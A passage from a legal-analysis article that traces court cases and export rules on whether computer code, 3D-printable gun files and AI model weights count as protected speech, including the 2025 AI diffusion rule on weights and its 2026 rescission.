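*Corley* also bears on a well-known objection to *Junger*. The Sixth Circuit had protected source code as "an expressive means" of exchanging ideas about programming. In his 2000 law review article *Are We Overprotecting Code?*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr replied that everything is an expressive means of exchanging information about itself. An inventor could write a description of a new padlock, but people would learn more by taking the lock apart. Similarly, the most instructive way to learn how to rob a bank is to rob one. If a thing counted as speech because it teaches people about itself, all conduct would count as speech.

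Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, endorses the objection and draws from the encryption cases only the modest rule that code can be speech. Whether a particular piece of code is speech is a separate question.

Newman offered a partial answer to Kerr. He compared CSS to the lock on a house and DeCSS to a skeleton key, which seems to concede Kerr's point, but he added that DeCSS differs from a key because it is also a form of communication. Kerr could reply that a padlock communicates too, in his sense. The better answer is that Kerr's argument applies only when the sole "expression" is information about the thing itself. The few lines of Lisp that Harold Abelson wrote for the *Bernstein* court express more than that, because they set out an ancient method for finding square roots, which a reader can criticise, rewrite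 in another language or carry out with a pencil. Programmers also write to one another in Lisp about many subjects, which locksmiths cannot do with padlocks.

This reply supports protecting source code that someone wrote for others to read. It is a weaker argument for protecting a file that nobody writes or reads, and from which people can learn only about the file itself, after taking it apart. The Sixth Circuit's wording covers all source code, whether or not it was written for people to read. Kerr was right to criticize that wording, though Junger's programs, which he wrote to teach students, deserved protection.

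### A device for recording video

The copy-protection law faced another challenge in 2016. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to publish a book on security research with examples of code that can bypass security measures. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an engineer, wanted to sell NeTVCR, a device that would defeat the protection on high-definition video signals. He also planned to publish its code so that others could improve it.

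Green's claim failed at the first appeal. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein and Selz's *DC Circuit Denies Injunction to Technologists* reports that the judges found he had not shown he was likely to have standing, because the government's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that an academic book like his would not break the law. Bernstein's suit had ended in much the same way.

That left Huang, who had asked for a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that protects a party until the court decides the case). In the D.C. Circuit's *Green v. United States Dep't of Justice* (2022), the government had conceded that code is expressive if someone writes it "so somebody can read it", so Judge David Tatel did not have to decide whether Huang's code was speech. The parties disputed whether the law was content-based, which would have required strict scrutiny.

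Huang's side could argue that the DMCA regulates code based on its content, because an official has to read a program to tell whether it defeats a digital lock. A Supreme Court ruling from earlier that year, *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), weakened this argument, as the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Computer Code Can Be Regulated Because of What It Does* show. The case concerned a city ordinance that treated signs advertising a business on the same site differently from signs advertising one elsewhere. The justices held that the ordinance was not content-based even though an inspector had to read a sign to know which rules applied, because the inspector read it only to learn where the business was. Tatel reasoned that officials enforcing the DMCA likewise read code only to learn what it does.

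The comparison is imperfect because a business's location is separate from what its sign says, whereas a program's function is exactly what its text spells out, so a ban on distributing the function also bans distributing the text. Still, Tatel's approach gives legislators a usable test, which is whether they can define the harm by what a machine does, without mentioning what a reader might learn. The DMCA met that test. Under intermediate scrutiny, Tatel accepted evidence that Huang's device would let people record almost anything a modern television can show, free of copy protection. He noted that Huang had spent most of his brief on strict scrutiny and had no meaningful answer under the less demanding standard.

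Two years later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024), Green and Huang asked the court to strike down the provisions altogether. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024) summarises their argument that the law stifles fair use of copyrighted works and acts as a prior restraint. Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides which users may bypass digital locks, which the plaintiffs saw as a system of speech licences. The judges disagreed. According to the Association of American Publishers, a trade group that had filed a brief in the case, they considered the ban closer to an ordinary law against trespass, which is not closely associated with expression. In *Bernstein*, Fletcher had found a close tie to expression because cryptographers publish source code to explain their ideas, but the D.C. Circuit found no such tie in breaking a digital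 lock.

### Guns from a printer

The closest successor to the encryption cases involved Defense Distributed, a Texas company that promotes gun rights. In 2012 and 2013 it posted files for making firearms and their parts, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that can be made at home with a 3D printer and has no serial number for police to trace. In May 2013 the State Department, which then controlled technical data on such guns under its weapons-export rules, told the company to take files down while officials considered whether the files needed a licence, a decision that took about two years.

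The company sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction against the government. A Texas judge refused, and in *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016) the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the refusal 2 to 1. The majority weighed the harm to each side without deciding whether the files were speech or whether the licence requirement was lawful. It reasoned that if the company won an injunction and later lost the case, the files would already be abroad and could not be recalled, whereas refusing the injunction would only delay the company if it later won.

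Judge Edith Jones dissented. She relied on *Corley* to treat the files as speech and considered the licence requirement a prior restraint on an American company publishing on the American internet. She had a point about the majority's method, because the Supreme Court had held in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms is an irreparable injury, so a delay in publishing is a significant harm. But the majority's comparison will appeal to judges facing early motions about dangerous files, because a mistake in the publisher's favour cannot be undone. Certpool's *Defense Distributed v. Department of State*, an entry in an online tracker of Supreme Court petitions, records that the justices declined to hear the company's appeal.

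The State Department then settled a case the government had been winning. Under the settlement, which became public in July 2018, it agreed to let the company publish its files without limit and to pay part of the company's legal costs. Washington State and several others immediately sued in Seattle to stop publication. On 31 July, the day before the company planned its full launch, Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the government's permission. In November 2019 he set the permission aside for good, because the Department had neither given Congress the legally required notice nor explained why it had changed its position.

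Lasnik based his decision on administrative law, but he considered free speech when he weighed the harms in 2018, and pointed out that the company could still email or mail the files to customers inside the United States. By 2020, judges in Texas and Washington had ruled for those who wanted to keep the files offline, and no appeals court had decided whether the First Amendment protects the files.

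### The 2020 rule for files that a machine can use

In January 2020 the government moved most non-military firearms from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, as it had moved encryption in 1996. The move created a problem. Because of the published exclusion, anyone could have freed a gun file from control by uploading it. Commerce therefore wrote an exception into section 734.7. A file stays under the EAR, even after someone has posted it online, if it meets all of these conditions:

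- It is software or technology for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism).
- The person has posted it on the internet in an electronic format. The rule gives two examples: AMF, a format for 3D printing, and G-code, which lists the movements of a machine tool.
- It is ready for insertion into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that will use it to make the gun or part.

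Posting such a file where foreigners can download it counts as an export, which requires a licence for almost every country. The rule does not cover a gunsmith's manual, a printed drawing or an essay on the Liberator.

The states sued again, and another Seattle judge stopped the transfer of these files in March 2020. The Ninth Circuit lifted that order in 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. Neither court ruled on free speech.

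This exception is the closest precedent for controlling digital files after publication, and its drafters evidently learned from the 1990s. The encryption rules covered source code that professors showed to one another, and neither Patel nor Fletcher accepted the government's claim that it cared only about "functional capacity". In 2020 Commerce wrote a functional test into the rule itself, based on whether a machine can use the file as posted. That test makes the rule much easier to defend as content-neutral, but it leaves a gap because free software can often convert a design file that isn't ready for a printer into one that is.

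Narrow drafting doesn't answer all of Fletcher's objections, though. A person who wants to publicly post the design for a printable receiver must still ask an official for permission, and the official decides case by case. Fletcher faulted the encryption scheme for its open-ended discretion and lack of prompt review in court. No appeals court has decided whether the firearms exception has the same faults.

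### New Jersey and the Third Circuit

While the federal government was changing its position, New Jersey's attorney general sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter in July 2018. That November, the state legislature made it a crime to give anyone except licensed gun manufacturers digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm or its parts, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (Richmond Journal of Law and Technology, 2026). Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged both measures, then spent years arguing over whether a Texas or a New Jersey court should hear the case.

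The company resumed online distribution in 2020 with a system for screening visitors. It refuses files to people outside the United States and to unlicensed people in New Jersey.

The appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania ruled on 12 February 2026. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment can cover code but that no court may assume it does. The person who invokes the amendment must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose, use or intent, falls outside the amendment altogether, so the government need not justify restricting it under any level of First Amendment scrutiny. Krause told courts to consider five things:

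1. the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
2. how people use it in context;
3. who is communicating through it, and with whom;
4. the purpose for which it operates;
5. what, if anything, it communicates.

She quoted Kerr's examples of the bank robbery and a kick in the shins, and she rejected *Junger*'s comparison between code and musical scores because playing music is always expressive, while a program can carry out a task that expresses nothing. This criticism is fair. The player piano roll, one of Patel's examples in *Bernstein*, proves less than it seems to for the same reason, since the machine it drives plays music.

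Her use of cases about navigational charts is less convincing. Judges have compared aeronautical charts to compasses and treated them as products, which lets pilots sue over faulty ones. That does not mean a legislature could forbid people to publish an accurate chart.

Krause never applied the five factors to a gun file, because the company had not given her enough facts. It had sued over "digital firearms information", a category that ranged from printable gun parts to plain text files about federal gun law. New Jersey's statute does not cover the text files, and the company's complaint did not make clear which of the other files the statute covers, how people use them or what they convey. The company claimed only that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. The trial judge had invited the plaintiffs to add details, but they declined, and the panel upheld the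 dismissal of their suit. The ruling therefore does not establish that printable gun files are unprotected or that New Jersey's law is constitutional. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even judged that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection, since the court accepted that code can qualify.

In August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to intervene. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) offers another reply to Kerr, arguing that courts should first accept code as speech and consider what it does only when they ask whether the government may restrict it. Courts already treat threats and incitement as speech, despite the real harm they cause, and then ask when the state may punish them. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a threat frightens someone who understands it, while a printer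 follows code without understanding it. But the order of the questions affects who has to produce evidence. The speaker has to produce evidence about the code if courts consider function at the start, while the government has to produce evidence about the harm if they consider it later.

The petition also claims that the appeals courts conflict, and they do, at least in their rules. The Sixth Circuit treats source code as speech without the further proof that the Third Circuit requires. The practical difference may be smaller, since Junger's teaching programs would easily satisfy Krause's factors. The petition overstates its support from the D.C. Circuit. It says Tatel observed in *Green* that writing and communicating code "qualifies as First Amendment protected speech", but those words describe Huang's position, and Tatel went on to say that he didn't need to decide the point.

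The Supreme Court's docket entry for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The justices asked for a response in September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. At the start of December, the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case.

Defense Distributed reports that two weeks after Krause's ruling, a federal judge in Florida called it persuasive, adopted its five factors and refused temporary relief to plaintiffs whose pleadings lacked the facts to apply them. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from the same suit, names the San Francisco City Attorney and the Attorney General of California as defendants.

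Another judge in that Florida district, Anne Conway, had considered AI output in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit by a mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's answers. Conway let most of the suit proceed, writing that at that stage she was not prepared to hold that the answers were speech. She did not rule on code or weights.

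### What the government has to aim at

| Case | Code | Rule | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Corley*, Second Circuit, 2001 | DeCSS, in source and object code | DMCA ban on trafficking in tools that defeat digital locks | Intermediate scrutiny | Injunction against posting and linking upheld |
| *Defense Distributed v. Department of State*, Fifth Circuit, 2016 | Files for making guns | State Department licence before posting | Balance of harms; no ruling on speech | Company denied a preliminary injunction |
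| *Green*, D.C. Circuit, 2022 | Code for Huang's video device | DMCA bans on bypassing digital locks and on trafficking in tools for it | Intermediate scrutiny | Huang denied a preliminary injunction |
| *Green*, D.C. Circuit, 2024 | No single program; a challenge to the provisions as a whole | The same bans and the process for exemptions | Overbreadth and prior restraint | Challenge rejected |
| *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, opinion by Krause, 2026 | Gun files that the complaint did not clearly identify | Criminal ban on giving printable-gun code to unlicensed people | Five factors for coverage; no scrutiny applied | Suit dismissed |

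The government won every time, usually helped by what the code does when someone runs it. That function brought the DMCA under the easier test and gave Krause her reason for demanding proof of expression. But function helps a government only if the rule is really about function, which is how Krause herself read *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). There the Supreme Court assumed that data on doctors' prescriptions was a mere commodity, but still struck down a state's limits on selling it because the state wanted to suppress drug companies' marketing.

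These victories are also narrower than they appear in the table. Only *Corley* reached an appeals court after a full trial. No court in the five cases upheld, on the merits, a rule requiring people to get official permission before publishing code. The DMCA and New Jersey's statute prohibit certain acts and leave courts to decide whether someone has broken the law. The State Department did require permission in advance, but the Fifth Circuit never decided whether it could. Fletcher's panel in *Bernstein* is the only group of appeals judges to have decided that question about code. It ruled against the government, but its own court later withdrew the opinion.

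## What did the January 2025 rule control, and what became of it?

The Biden administration added model weights to the Commerce Control List a week before it left office. Its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), mostly concerned chips. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies, and gave most other countries a quota of computing power. The control on weights consisted of one entry on the list, ECCN 4E091, and some provisions on who could receive the weights and how they had to store them.

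BIS issued the document as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. It came into force on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so in practice no one ever had to comply with 4E091. Its text still matters to the free-speech question because it shows one way to control weights without restricting publication.

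### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the unpublished "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters meant any values the model learned in training, which included the weights and a few related numbers.

The letter E in the code stands for technology. BIS had therefore classified weights as technology rather than software, a question the EAR had left open. This brought weights under the deemed-export rule, so showing controlled weights to a foreign colleague in California would have counted as an export. BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or in one of 18 listed places, mostly close allies, but a foreign researcher on a short visit would not have qualified.

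BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Architectures are often public, or a rival can work them out, but producing new weights for a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily. Because the file is easy to copy, a single theft or careless resale could give a terrorist group permanent use of all the model's capabilities.

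BIS was concerned about step-by-step instructions for making chemical or biological weapons and AI agents that carry out advanced cyberattacks, among other dangers. It did not separate the danger of what a model tells people from the danger of what it does, although the cases on DVDs and video devices depended on whether the government was targeting function.

### Working out the threshold

BIS used training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability. It reasoned that, for a given architecture, models trained with more compute generally perform better. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they would have known in advance whether the rule was likely to apply. BIS accepted that someone might later find a better measure.

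The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because the weights of smaller models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models, so a lower threshold would have been useless. The bureau expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier.

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

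> compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly four more. For a model with one trillion (10¹²) parameters:

- Training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 15 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the line.
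- Training on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 20 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over it.

A model of this size would cross the line at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

The formula covers only the first and largest stage of training, but the rule also counted later stages, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). The model trained on 15 trillion tokens is only 10²⁵ operations short of the threshold, so later training equal to a ninth of the original amount would make it subject to the controls. Developers now do much of this later training by having a model attempt problems and learn from its scored answers. The rule did not count the "collection and curation" of training data, and lawyers could dispute whether generating those answers was training or data collection.

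The formula can also overstate the total, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Training a model that has a trillion weights but uses 100 billion of them at a time takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for 20 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the threshold. The formula can understate the total too, because it ignores the work of relating each token to the others in a passage, which grows as passages get longer.

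A more serious problem is that the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't measure its ability. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers, to pass on some of the large model's ability with a small fraction of the compute. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ operations would therefore fail to cover a growing number of capable models, while still covering large models that were trained inefficiently.

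### Published weights and the models built on them

4E091 did not cover weights that had been published, as section 734.7 defines the term. BIS said it excluded them because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, and thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups use open weights to study safety and build defences against cyberattacks, and small companies have used them to make some of the best translation software.

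These reasons are all practical. BIS did not say that the First Amendment required the exemption, and it promised to keep watching for risks that might justify a different policy. Whether the government could have required a licence for publication is a separate constitutional question.

Under the exemption, a company could also download open weights, train them further and keep the new weights secret without bringing them under control, provided the extra training used less than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If a company had added 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁵, the total would have exceeded the threshold, but the new weights would have stayed outside 4E091. The limit on extra training could rise, since BIS tied it to the progress of open models.

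BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, reasoning that nobody has much incentive to steal a closed model when a better one is free to download. The control threshold could therefore rise as open models improved. If someone published a model whose abilities took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to match, closed models trained with less than that would no longer be controlled, and the allowance for building on open weights would rise to a quarter of that figure, or 5 × 10²⁵. The exemption applied no matter who had published the open model, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American export control by releasing good enough weights.

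The floor would have been hard to apply. Exporters would have had to compare models on a range of common benchmarks, then work out how many operations it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one. They could have done this themselves using published guidance, or asked BIS. But the number of operations needed depends on the developer's training methods, and BIS observed that closed developers had private techniques that got more ability out of the same compute. A company with very efficient methods might have built a model better than any open one, using fewer operations than an ordinary developer would need to match the best open one. It isn't clear whether that model would have been exempt.

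### Who could receive controlled weights

The licence requirement applied to every country, including allies. BIS thought that weights were at some risk of theft wherever they went, and that a worldwide requirement would let it attach conditions even to low-risk transfers. Under the regulation itself, BIS would presume against an application only when the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered outside the United States and the 18 listed places. In one passage, however, BIS wrote that it would presume against every application.

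Most recipients inside that group would not have needed a licence, because of an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It covered companies with headquarters in the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Norway or one of ten European Union countries. These companies could also receive weights at sites elsewhere, though not in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. No other exception in the EAR applied to weights.

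For security, the exception required the recipient to store the weights in a facility that followed three paragraphs of the guidelines for "validated end users", the data centres that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves in advance to receive large numbers of chips. The facility did not need that approval itself. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the full guidelines covered ownership, supply chains, staff, cybersecurity specific to AI, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest security standard for cloud services. Facilities did not have to comply with the three paragraphs until January 2026.

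Here is how these provisions would have treated the six acts of the California company, if its closed model was over the threshold and better than any open one:

| Act | Treatment under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| (a) Keeping the file on a server in California | No licence needed, and no new duty to guard the file |
| (b) Copying it to the company's own data centre abroad | No licence needed if the site met the storage conditions and was not in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
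| (c) Handing it to a foreign colleague in California | No licence needed if the colleague was a permanent regular employee |
| (d) Selling it to a foreign firm | Usually no licence needed for a firm from the listed places that met the storage conditions; for others, a licence that BIS would presumably refuse |
| (e) Posting it for anyone to download | Outside 4E091 |
| (f) Letting a foreign customer use the model remotely | No new restriction |

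BIS intended the rule to control where weights were stored while letting people around the world use the models through apps and online services. The June 2026 order did nearly the reverse by restricting remote use.

### Models trained abroad

The rule also reached weights that had never been in the United States. Export law has "foreign direct product" rules, under which something made abroad is subject to the EAR if its makers used certain American technology or equipment. BIS wrote a new one for weights, which applied when a developer abroad trained a model over the threshold on advanced chips or servers subject to the EAR. BIS believed that nobody could train such a model without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology.

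Suppose a Brazilian company trained a model of this kind in Brazil and wanted to sell a private copy of the weights to a company in Chile. Neither country was on the list, so the seller would have needed an American licence, which BIS would have refused by default. Finishing the training on other chips would not have helped, because further training did not take the weights outside the rule. The company could have avoided the control by publishing the weights.

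BIS also warned cloud companies. A provider that rented out computers to train a controlled model for the American subsidiary of a Swiss company, for example, was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. BIS saw a substantial risk that the weights would go to the Swiss parent without a licence and that the provider would have helped break the law.

### Objections to the design

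Industry and American partners and allies protested the rule's likely effects, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's docket (2025) received 67 comments on the rule, whose chip quotas affected far more companies than its control on weights.

Allies had good reason to object, because the list of favoured places left out Poland, Portugal and Greece, all members of NATO. A bank in Warsaw that wanted to run a leading closed model on its own servers, perhaps to keep its customers' data private, would have faced a presumption of refusal. It could still have used the model remotely, but that would not have met its need for privacy. American developers stood to lose such sales, and BIS had recognised that they might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers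 well.

Another objection is that the exemption for published weights would have let a developer give its weights to the whole world, including China, without permission, even though it could not easily have sold one copy to the Warsaw bank. BIS could answer in January 2025 that no open model was known to have crossed the threshold and that closed developers guarded their best weights closely. Few companies would give away a model that was very expensive to train just to avoid a licence application. But the exemption had no upper limit, so it would have covered an open model of any size or ability, and BIS was relying on developers' commercial interests to keep the most dangerous weights private.

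Civil-liberties objections to the 2025 rule are weaker than those to the encryption rules because the 2025 rule, unlike the earlier ones, kept the exclusion for published material. A scholar could have posted weights as freely as before. The speech the rule might have burdened was private. An American laboratory would have needed a licence to share unpublished weights with a university in São Paulo for a joint study, and the researchers might reasonably have said that they were exchanging scientific work. Whether such a private transfer is speech is a harder question than whether publication is.

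I don't put much weight on the argument that the rule was useless because determined spies could steal weights anyway. BIS designed the storage conditions partly to prevent theft, and a control can be worthwhile even if some people evade it. The doubts about measuring ability by compute, and about the movable floor, are more serious because they affect whether the rule would have covered the right models.

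### A rescission by press release

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it was ending the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The Department said that officials had told enforcement staff not to apply the rule and that a replacement would follow. It said it wanted to keep the United States at the front of AI innovation.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, points out in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement came in two slightly different versions. The web page said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said that it had "initiated" one. The difference caused confusion. An agency normally has to publish a new regulation to repeal an old one, and Commerce had not done so. ECCN 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal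 Regulations, and its compliance date arrived on 15 May.

A formal repeal was slow to appear. According to the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined one. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

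Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the press release was itself a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, so that Congress has a chance to reject them. Commerce replied that the press release only announced the start of a process, and acknowledged that the 2025 regulations would remain in the Code until that process was complete.

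On 12 May 2026, GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final and so was not ready for review. But it found that the decision not to enforce the rule was final, applied to every exporter and changed what they had to do in practice. The law therefore required Commerce to submit that decision to Congress before it took effect, and Pillsbury reports that Commerce had not done so. The rule itself remained in force, though nobody enforced it.

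Sources from this period disagree because they use "rescinded" in different senses. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws, labelled the rule "now defunct" while it was still on the books. GAO said that it remained legally in effect. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) wrote around mid-2026 that BIS had announced a rescission but had not yet formally carried it out, which is the most accurate description. A company that asked officials in 2025 whether it needed a licence to export controlled weights would have received an answer that conflicted with the regulations.

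The non-enforcement policy also made the rule hard to challenge in court. A developer who sued over 4E091 after May 2025 would have faced no concrete threat of enforcement, the same problem that ended Bernstein's suit.

### The law since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026, in an interim final rule titled *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The interim final rule says the government had never enforced those regulations. Morrison Foerster confirms that the repeal removed ECCN 4E091. A few provisions survive, including an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, but none of those it names controls weights.

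ECCN 4E091 therefore no longer exists in law, after 22 months on the control list. The separate rule for models trained abroad now applies to nothing, because it covered only weights under that entry. The repeal is already in effect, though the public can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

Most of the November rule concerns the computers that produce weights. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed places. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the chip controls by remotely renting the same chips in another country. BIS wants to make it harder for such companies to train and run advanced models, which it calls "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in the rule because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

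In 2025 BIS argued that it needed both kinds of control because a rival could obtain a leading model either by training one or by getting hold of the weights. The current rules address the first route in detail but have no entry written for the second. Closed weights can still be subject to the EAR as unlisted technology or software, and general restrictions on dangerous uses and recipients still apply. BIS can also restrict a particular export by is-informed letter.

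## Are model weights speech?

No American court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. Two rulings from 2026 dealt with related questions. In March, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports, a court found that California could probably require AI developers to disclose facts about their training data, because the law compelled only commercial speech, which gets less protection. Judge Rita Lin later held that the government had violated the First Amendment rights of Anthropic, an American AI developer, by blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk, according to giga.law's *Judge Says U.S. Ban Violated Anthropic's First Amendment Rights*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that took part in Bernstein's case and supported Anthropic in court, saw the blacklisting as punishment for the company's public refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous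 weapons and domestic spying. Any company punished for its opinions could bring the same claim, so it does not depend on whether model weights are speech.

Scholars and advocates have therefore argued the question mostly among themselves. In March 2024, while NTIA was collecting comments for its report on open-weight models, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla led a joint letter to the Commerce Department. Citing the encryption cases, the letter warned that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Rozenshtein replied within days that weights are nothing like the source code in those cases. In October 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still called the answer unclear, and argued that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections regardless.

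Whether model weights are speech probably depends on what someone is doing with them. A scientist who publishes weights as part of a study has a reasonable claim to be speaking, but it is hard to say the same of a company that ships them as a product. Even if weights are not speech, people who want to use a model may have rights of their own.

### From two numbers to a trillion

Suppose a biologist counts how often crickets chirp at three temperatures. She hears 82 chirps a minute at 60°F, 118 at 70°F and 163 at 80°F. The standard method for fitting a straight line to such points gives:

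> chirps per minute = 4.05 × temperature − 162.5

A scientist publishes a line that predicts how often crickets chirp from the temperature. Its slope, 4.05, and intercept, −162.5, are plainly scientific speech, and a government that required a licence to print them would lose in court. They are also weights of a kind, because a procedure calculated them from data and a program can apply them to a new input. At 75°F, they predict about 141 chirps a minute.

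Much stays the same when the two numbers become a trillion. Nobody chose 4.05, just as no developer chooses a particular weight. Size alone can't distinguish the two cases. Reading a trillion numbers at one per second would take nearly 32,000 years, but publishing a human genome is still science even though nobody reads through its three billion letters.

A reader can learn from the 4.05 that each extra degree adds about four chirps, but a single weight in a large model has no such meaning on its own, so a weights file is not a list of findings. The weights are also partly arbitrary. The cricket data determine one best line, but a developer can reorder the small sums that a layer of a model computes side by side, move the weights to match, and get a different file that gives the same answers. A layer with only ten such sums allows more than 3.6 million orders.

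People who argue that weights are protected speech can fairly reply that a single letter means nothing on its own either, and that writers can word the same idea in many ways. The whole file may express something even though no single number in it does. But they would still have to explain what it expresses and to whom.

Whether numbers count as speech also depends on their context. Readers find the cricket numbers in a paper that explains them. If the biologist sent the same two numbers to a greenhouse controller that opens the vents, few judges would call the message speech. Similarly, a research group may post weights beside a paper so that others can check its results, while a company may copy them to a data centre so that a machine can run them. Krause's five factors for computer code, which include how people use it and who is communicating with whom, would distinguish the two cases.

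Writers on weights mostly rely on four criteria: human authorship, human readability, function and editorial choice. None of them sorts even the easy cases correctly:

| Item | Did a person write each symbol? | Can people read it directly? | Does a machine act on it? | Did people choose what went into it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cricket line in a journal (speech) | No | Yes | It can | Yes |
| Source code written for colleagues (speech) | Yes | Yes | Yes, once compiled | Yes |
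| Music CD (speech) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Padlock (not speech) | No symbols | No | It is a machine | Yes |
| Large model's weights | No | Barely | Yes | Yes |

The CD gives the same, or nearly the same, answers as the weights. Anyone who wants to deny protection to the weights has to explain how the weights differ from a CD.

### Human authorship

The best-known argument against protection arose from a California bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, or to take precautions against misuse. A developer cannot maintain such precautions after releasing the weights, so the bill would have restricted some open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

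While the bill was still pending, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that the free-speech objection to it was weak, though they disagreed about whether it was good policy. They argued that weights are almost never a human being's expression, because no human writes them. They said weights also fail the test from the flag-burning cases, because nobody designs them to convey a particular message and nobody who looked at them would be likely to understand one.

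The cricket line refutes the simplest version of this argument. If speech required a person to choose each symbol, photographs and most published statistics would lose protection. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, adds that people direct what a model learns and how, even though machines do the learning.

The message test is not much better. The Supreme Court loosened it in *Hurley* (1995), a dispute over who could march in a parade. The Court observed that requiring a clear message would exclude some music and all nonsense verse, whereas courts protect a symphony without asking what it means.

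A more careful version of the argument still holds. When the biologist publishes 4.05, she asserts it, and a colleague can tell her that she is wrong. It is hard to say what a developer asserts by releasing a general-purpose model. Salib and his co-authors point out that ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing. It can also name Paul as the best Beatle, even if nobody at the company agrees. Developers build these models to be able to produce almost anything, including statements that neither the developer nor the user believes.

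The First Amendment protects encyclopedia publishers even though they don't know or endorse every sentence they print. But somebody wrote each entry, and an editor could have read it before publication. Nobody can read all of a model's answers in advance, because most of them depend on questions that no one has asked yet. This lack of authorship, rather than the fact that a machine computes the answers, weakens the developer's claim to be speaking through the weights.

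### Human readability

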